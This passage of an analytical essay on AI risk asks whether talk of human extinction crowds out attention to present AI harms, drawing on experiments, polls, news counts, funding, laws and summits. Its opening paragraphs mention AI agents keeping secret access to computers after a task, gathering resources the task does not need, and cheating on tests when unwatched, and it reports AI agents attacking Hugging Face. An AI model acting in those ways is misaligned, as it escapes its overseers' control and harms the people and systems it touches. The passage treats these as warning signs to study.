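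Companies already have, or could collect, the most informative figures about self-improvement. Cunningham and colleagues ask them to publish what shares of their research budgets they spend on people, on experiments and on running AI researchers. One version of their model implies that spending on running AI researchers would have to reach at least half the budget before self-improvement could sustain itself. If that share rose quickly and progress accelerated without more chips, a sudden takeover would become more plausible. If AI did most of the research for several years and progress stayed steady, people would probably have longer to learn from weaker systems, and a reasonable person should lower her estimate of the risk.

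Evidence about conduct would be clearer if it came from systems with their normal safeguards on. An agent that kept secret access to computers after finishing its task, or gathered resources the task didn't need, would be much more worrying than one that cheated on a test. So would a series of incidents that outsiders discovered before the developer did. It would be reassuring if, after developers stopped rewarding cheating, more capable models cheated less even when they had good opportunities and believed nobody was watching.

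Carlsmith and Soares also disagreed about whether people would respond to a warning, and the incidents of 2026 are a small test of this. Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring companies to report incidents inside their laboratories, allowing independent auditors to examine systems before the companies use them, and preparing ways to pause automated research. If governments adopted such rules within a year or two and companies accepted the resulting delays, Carlsmith's expectation that people can stop a failure from spreading would seem more plausible. Soares's pessimism would seem more plausible if the same kind of attack happened again because a company had left the same gap in its security, even if nobody was hurt.

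## Does talk of extinction reduce attention to present harms?

The claim that talk of extinction crowds out present harms can be tested only by specifying whose attention is meant, how to measure it and what to compare it with. A voter can worry about extinction without worrying less about her job, but an editor who puts extinction on the front page has to leave another story off it. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026), a review of research, cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential plans for governing AI can create a "visibility gap" around documented harms. Talk of extinction is to blame for such a gap only if people would have seen those harms more clearly without that talk. The answer may differ for the public, the press, research funders and lawmakers.

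### What the public worries about

The most direct evidence comes from *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich, ran three online experiments between February and June 2024. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. One group read five headlines, each with a few lines of text, about AI as a threat to humanity. A second group read about present dangers, a third read about benefits, and a control group read nothing. ChatGPT had rewritten real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that they would differ in topic but not in tone.

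Participants then rated how capable AI was of causing various outcomes, how likely those outcomes were within ten years, and how significant they would be. Reading about extinction raised ratings of AI's capability to cause a catastrophe by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first experiment and by 0.25 in the third. The table shows the effect of the same headlines on ratings of present harms, compared with the control group.

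| What participants rated about present harms | Experiment | Scale | Change in points | Adjusted P |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them | First | 1–5 | +0.18 | below 0.01 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–5 | +0.12 | 0.22 |
| AI's capability to cause them | Third | 1–10 | +0.14 | 0.56 |
| Their likelihood | Second | 1–10 | +0.36 | 0.37 |
| Their likelihood | Third | 1–10 | +0.07 | 0.71 |
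| Their impact | Second | 1–10 | −0.42 | 0.051 |
| Their impact | Third | 1–10 | +0.11 | 0.67 |

A low P value means chance alone would rarely produce a difference this large. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the P values because they had registered 69 hypotheses in advance. With that many tests, about three would pass the usual 5 per cent threshold by chance even if the headlines had no effect.

The only clear result goes against the critics. In the first experiment, people who had read about extinction thought AI more capable of causing present harms. The only result that favours the critics is the fall of 0.42 points in the second experiment, which just misses the threshold. The fall did not recur in the third experiment, which was larger and in which everyone rated every statement instead of just one. Its published figures imply a 95 per cent range from a fall of about 0.2 points to a rise of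 about 0.4. A small distracting effect is therefore still possible, but a fall as large as 0.42 looks unlikely.

Even after reading about extinction, participants also rated AI as more capable of causing present harms than existential ones, and thought present harms more likely. Their main concerns were ethical problems, bias, misinformation and lost jobs. In a summary from the University of Zurich, Hoes says that discussion of long-term risks is "not automatically occurring at the expense of alertness to present problems". Hoes is right to include "automatically", because the experiments don't rule out distraction in other circumstances.

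One limitation is that the comparison was with people who read nothing. If a newspaper prints five stories about extinction in place of five about discrimination, its readers also miss what they would have learned about discrimination. To measure that loss, researchers would have to compare people who read about extinction with people who read about present dangers. The ratings also didn't make participants choose between the two kinds of risk, since anyone could give both ten out of ten. And reading five headlines in one sitting is very different from following the news for weeks.

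Psychologists use the term "finite pool of worry" for the idea that people can worry only so much, so a new fear pushes out an old one. In the first experiment, both kinds of concern rose together, which suggests that fears about AI don't work this way, at least in the short run. Someone who learns that AI might be dangerous in one way may trust it less in general.

### Opinion before and after September 2026

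Polls cover a longer period than an experiment, and talk of extinction was unusually heavy in the weeks after Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) found that 71 per cent of Americans in June 2026 expected AI to reduce the number of jobs over the next twenty years, up from 64 per cent in 2024. CBS News' *Most Americans doubt U.S. government will ensure AI is used appropriately* (2026) reported that a majority in a May survey also expected job losses. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), based on interviews with 2,051 people from 16 to 18 September, about a week after the resignation, found that concern about jobs was still widespread. Most people worried that AI would act on its own to harm people, but even more worried that people would use it to harm others.

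At the end of September, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) similarly found that 73 per cent of Americans were concerned about a possible threat to human survival, but Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at the university, said Americans were "much more worried" about people using AI to harm others. *Americans expect a jobless AI boom* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports on an October survey of over 7,300 adults by CivicScience for Axios, in which respondents expected AI to bring economic growth but not jobs.

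Concern about jobs and misuse didn't fall noticeably, as it should have if extinction had displaced people's other worries. But the polls asked different questions, and none of them can show how worried people would have been if Coxon had stayed at Anthropic. Questions about AI in general are even less useful here. YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) reports that 53 per cent of Democrats and 29 per cent of Republicans considered AI's risks very serious, but not which risks they had in mind.

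Worrying about AI is also different from treating it as a priority. Narayanan and Kapoor point to Gallup polls in which only about half a per cent of people name AI, or advancing technology, as the country's most important problem. Most people who tell pollsters they are worried about AI usually think about other things. Prices, elections and wars therefore probably draw far more public attention away from unfair algorithms than talk of extinction does.

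Talk of extinction may not draw much attention away from present harms. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that concern rises when campaigners talk about nearby harms, such as lost jobs, damaged relationships and poor mental health. They argue that people avoid thinking about death and find it hard to connect extinction with their own lives. In March 2026 the Social Change Lab reported a randomised trial in which 3,467 British adults read about different AI harms. Extinction scored lowest for willingness to act, at 14 out of 100. In February 2026, about 300 people attended the largest protest so far by PauseAI, which campaigns on extinction.

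Those results make it hard to believe that extinction holds people's attention so strongly that they ignore everything else. They also raise the worry that campaigners who lead with extinction may waste effort that could have won support for rules against several kinds of harm. All of this work came before the autumn of 2026, when the same message suddenly reached a much larger audience, so researchers should repeat the work, along with the Zurich experiments.

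### What newspapers have covered

Crowding out is more plausible in newspapers, which have limited space. Two studies from 2025 counted what journalists wrote about AI's dangers between January 2022 and October 2024, a period that includes the release of ChatGPT and the 2023 statement on extinction. The larger study, *Global Perspectives of AI Risks and Harms* (Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos, 2025), collected 16,312 English-language articles from 27 countries that mentioned some harm or danger from AI. The table gives the share of articles that mentioned each kind. The shares add up to more than 100 per cent because one article could mention several.

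| Kind of risk | Examples | Share of articles |
|---|---|---|
| Societal | Lost jobs, political deception | 50.6% |
| Legal and rights-related | Privacy, discrimination, copyright | 32.9% |
| Cognitive | Over-reliance, harm to mental health | 14.2% |
| Content safety | Child abuse material, harassment | 8.3% |
| Existential | Human extinction, loss of control | 7.2% |
| Environmental | Carbon emissions, water use | 1.9% |

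Discrimination and bias alone appeared in 13 per cent of the articles, nearly twice as many as mentioned existential risk. Right-leaning outlets mentioned existential risk in 9.1 per cent of their articles, compared with 6.8 per cent for left-leaning outlets.

These figures give a rough upper limit on how much coverage extinction could have displaced. About 1,180 articles mentioned existential risk and about 2,120 mentioned discrimination. If editors had replaced every article that mentioned existential risk with a new one about discrimination, coverage of discrimination would have grown by a little over half. The real loss must be far smaller, because editors would have filled most of the space with other news. There is a stronger case that environmental harm was neglected, with only about 300 articles, but the other kinds of risk took up far more space than extinction did.

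The count has weaknesses. Allaham and colleagues used OpenAI's GPT-4o to sort the articles, and it put about 15 per cent of 1,060 examples that they had also sorted by hand in a plainly wrong category. They could download only about a quarter of the articles they wanted, mainly because of paywalls and missing pages. They also gave a passing remark the same weight as a front-page investigation, which may do far more to set the agenda.

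The second study, *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*, covers six countries over the same period. The same three researchers wrote it using the same news database, so it is not independent confirmation. It found that 20 per cent of American articles mentioned failures of AI safety, compared with 37 per cent that mentioned social, economic or environmental harm. But the safety category combines extinction with ordinary faults. Right-leaning outlets wrote about AI wiping out humanity, while left-leaning ones wrote about how easily users could get round ChatGPT's restrictions. Anyone who counts coverage of "AI safety" therefore has to check what the articles are about.

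### The resignation and the agent attacks

Narayanan and Kapoor argue that the media give extinction more attention than better-grounded dangers. They say that when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face in the summer of 2026, the attack made only a few headlines, while Coxon's resignation got orders of magnitude more attention.

They give no count, and the available figures for the resignation are rough. The Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* says that his post had more than 115 million views. Ground News, a news aggregator, listed 819 articles under *Anthropic Researcher Quits, Says AI Labs 'Gambling With Our Lives'*, though many may be copies of the same report. "Orders of magnitude" should mean at least a hundredfold, which would leave the attack with about eight articles at most. It surely received more, so the phrase is probably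 too strong for the number of articles, though it may be fair for how many people heard about each event.

Even if the gap was that wide, the resignation didn't take coverage away from the attack while it was news, because the attack came first. The comparison shows that journalists and readers preferred a personal story about the end of the world to a technical story with no ordinary victims. That preference could still crowd out coverage of present harms later, if editors learned from September to ask for more stories about extinction and fewer about faulty or unfair systems.

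There is also some evidence that talk of extinction can increase attention to present harms. In Hindustan Times' *America’s great AI freakout has begun*, Rakesh Shah of the security company Quest Software says that the posts from Anthropic researchers and the Hugging Face attack together changed how his customers talk. They now prepare for a break-in that they used to assume would never happen. Ketryx, which sells compliance software to makers of medical devices, decided that week to review all its systems for managing risk. Its chief executive said that about half of his customers, whose errors could lead to an injection with the wrong drug, had raised worries about AI in that week's calls. These are only two anecdotes from companies that sell security or compliance software, but they show how a warning about extinction can lead someone to check for an ordinary fault.

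The reaction may also have depended on earlier anger about present problems. Fortune (2026) points out that when two well-known safety researchers, Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, left OpenAI in May 2024, hardly anyone was tracking public opposition to data centres. Polls show that opinion turned against the centres in February and March 2026. By the time Coxon resigned, 77 per cent of respondents in a Reuters/Ipsos survey were worried about higher electricity prices. If those worries made people more willing to listen to him, a present harm drew attention to extinction. But Fortune's evidence for this is mostly that the reaction came after the worries.

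Someone comparing coverage in August and September could not attribute the whole difference to what Coxon said about extinction, because several other things happened around the same time. The newsletter Interconnects notes that Coxon had arranged an exclusive story with the *Wall Street Journal* before he posted. On the same day, Daniel Kokotajlo, who also warns about AI, appeared on Joe Rogan's podcast. Interest in AI had already risen because of the Hugging Face attack and OpenAI's work on a famous problem in mathematics. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* describes Coxon as lighting a match to a pile of worrying developments.

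Search figures are just as hard to interpret. Independent en Español's *¿Cómo sobrevivir a un apocalipsis de IA?* reports that Google searches asking whether AI will kill us all rose by more than 5,000 per cent in September. That could mean a rise from 100 searches to about 5,100, or from 100,000 to about 5.1 million. Searches about AI and discrimination over the same weeks would be more informative, because they should fall if the critics are right.

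### Money

Whether AI safety takes money from AI ethics depends on what donors would otherwise have funded, which comparing the two fields' total funding would not show. Suppose a donor gives $10 million to safety research. If she would otherwise have given it to people studying discrimination, that is the crowding out critics describe. If she would have bought malaria nets, the loss falls on people at risk of malaria rather than on AI ethics. MacAskill's concession that longtermism would take resources from problems such as global poverty describes the second case. That case may be common among effective altruists, whose main alternative to AI safety is often another of the movement's causes.

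Some grants also belong to both fields, such as those for research into how models reach their decisions, so each field's total would depend on who classified the grants.

Work on extinction risk and work on present harms probably compete most inside AI companies, where the same managers divide staff and computing power between them. Outsiders rarely see those budgets. Swoboda and colleagues observe that companies' recent statements show strong concern about immediate harms that affect their brands. This concern gives people some protection from harms that embarrass a company, such as a chatbot insulting its users, but little protection to those who never use the product and are harmed out of public view.

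The largest sums in AI politics may go to neither preventing extinction nor reducing present harms. According to Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?*, the pro-AI political group Leading the Future started with more than $100 million. That is over five times the $20 million in AI safety grants from the US National Science Foundation that Shulman and Thornley called promising. If the group defeats a law against biased hiring software, it will do more damage to efforts against biased hiring than a foundation that funds alignment research instead.

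### Laws

In the summer of 2026, the European Union delayed the duties its AI Act places on high-risk systems, which include many of those used in hiring, credit and policing. At about the same time, its powers to enforce rules on general-purpose models took effect. A critic could argue that the law itself now crowds out attention to present harms, because it delays protection against discrimination while regulators turn to the most powerful models.

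California's AI laws are weak evidence that fear of extinction helps lawmakers protect workers. In September 2026, the month Coxon resigned, the state gained laws on auditing AI and on firing decisions made by AI alone. But in an election year, the legislature has to finish voting on nearly all its bills by the end of August, about a week before Coxon resigned. His warning might have influenced the governor's decision to sign the laws, but it is very unlikely to have influenced the votes.

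The European case is also weak evidence that talk of extinction reduces attention to present harms. Companies had pressed for relief from the high-risk duties, and people who want lighter regulation have reasons for delay that have nothing to do with extinction. The EU had also set the date for its powers over general-purpose models years earlier, and the rules for those models cover copyright and transparency as well as catastrophe.

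Swoboda and colleagues ask whether each supposed effect of extinction talk happened, whether the talk caused it, and whether it would distract anyone from present harms. The European delay happened, but neither of the other two points has been established. To find out whether extinction talk caused the delay, a historian would need to check drafts, minutes and lobbying records for signs that officials gave up time or political support for the high-risk rules to get the rules on general-purpose models. Laws on present harms and laws on catastrophic risk can also pass together, or fail together when their opponents are strong. In California in 2024, the governor signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed one on catastrophic risk, the opposite of what we would expect if attention to catastrophic risk simply crowded out present harms.

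### International summits

The international AI summits are the clearest case of extinction gaining official attention and then losing some of it. Britain held the first at Bletchley Park in November 2023, six months after the public statement on extinction, and called it the AI Safety Summit. The most capable models and the danger of losing control of them were high on the agenda. The Seoul summit in May 2024 kept safety as a theme and added innovation and inclusion. France called its February 2025 meeting the AI Action Summit and gave much more room to investment, jobs and public services. India called its February 2026 meeting the AI Impact Summit and emphasized development and wider access to AI.

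As safety became less prominent after 2023, jobs and inclusion moved up the agenda, so the victims of biased or abusive systems gained some attention. But much of the attention that safety lost went to economic growth and national competition for investment. This suggests that attention doesn't move only between extinction and present harms, and that critics who want governments to stop talking about extinction can't assume that governments will talk about discrimination instead.

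The summits' names are weak evidence about policy, though, because a host government chooses a theme partly to advertise itself, and its regulators may spend their time on something different.

### How to test the claim on lawmakers

Public ratings can't show how editors, funders or legislators will behave, because these people have to choose which issues to take up. A legislator has limited staff and hearing days. She also responds to what newspapers print and what rivals propose, so one group's change in focus can affect others in ways that a ten-minute survey doesn't capture. *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI* surveyed officials in 2022 and 2023. Repeating such surveys would show whether officials' concerns change, but researchers also need to know what officials do and what causes them to do it.

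A randomised trial could find out. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators. Researchers could assign some of their offices at random to four groups and give each group briefings of the same length and quality:

- one group would hear about an unrelated subject, such as water supply;
- one would hear about extinction;
- one would hear about present harms from AI;
- one would hear about both extinction and present harms.

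The researchers would then spend a year counting how many offices in each group introduced a bill, asked for a hearing or questioned an agency about present harms. The briefing on water supply is a control, needed because any briefing takes up time and critics claim that talk of extinction does more damage than an ordinary distraction. If the offices that heard about extinction did less about present harms than those that heard about water, talk of extinction would have crowded out present harms. Comparing the last two groups would come closer to the real dispute, because it would show whether people arguing for action on present harms get less of it when somebody else in the room is talking about extinction.

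Suppose that 30 per cent of offices would act on present harms after hearing about them alone. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a fall to 20 per cent, the researchers would need about 290 offices in each group, or about 1,160 in total. To detect a fall to 25 per cent, they would need about 1,250 in each group, or 5,000 in total, which is most of the legislators in the country. Legislators also talk to one another, so an office that heard only about water might soon hear about extinction from another office. Researchers could avoid this by giving every office in a state the same briefing, but with only 50 states to compare, they could detect only a very large effect.

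A similar trial could work with grant committees. Researchers would ask committees of experienced reviewers to divide a fixed budget among a set of proposals. Every committee would receive the same proposals on present harms. Half of the committees, chosen at random, would also receive several strong proposals on extinction, and the other half would receive equally strong proposals on another subject. With newspapers, researchers would have to rely on chance events. For instance, they could compare extinction stories that broke on quiet days with similar ones that a hurricane or an election pushed off the front page, and count the stories about present harms over the following weeks.
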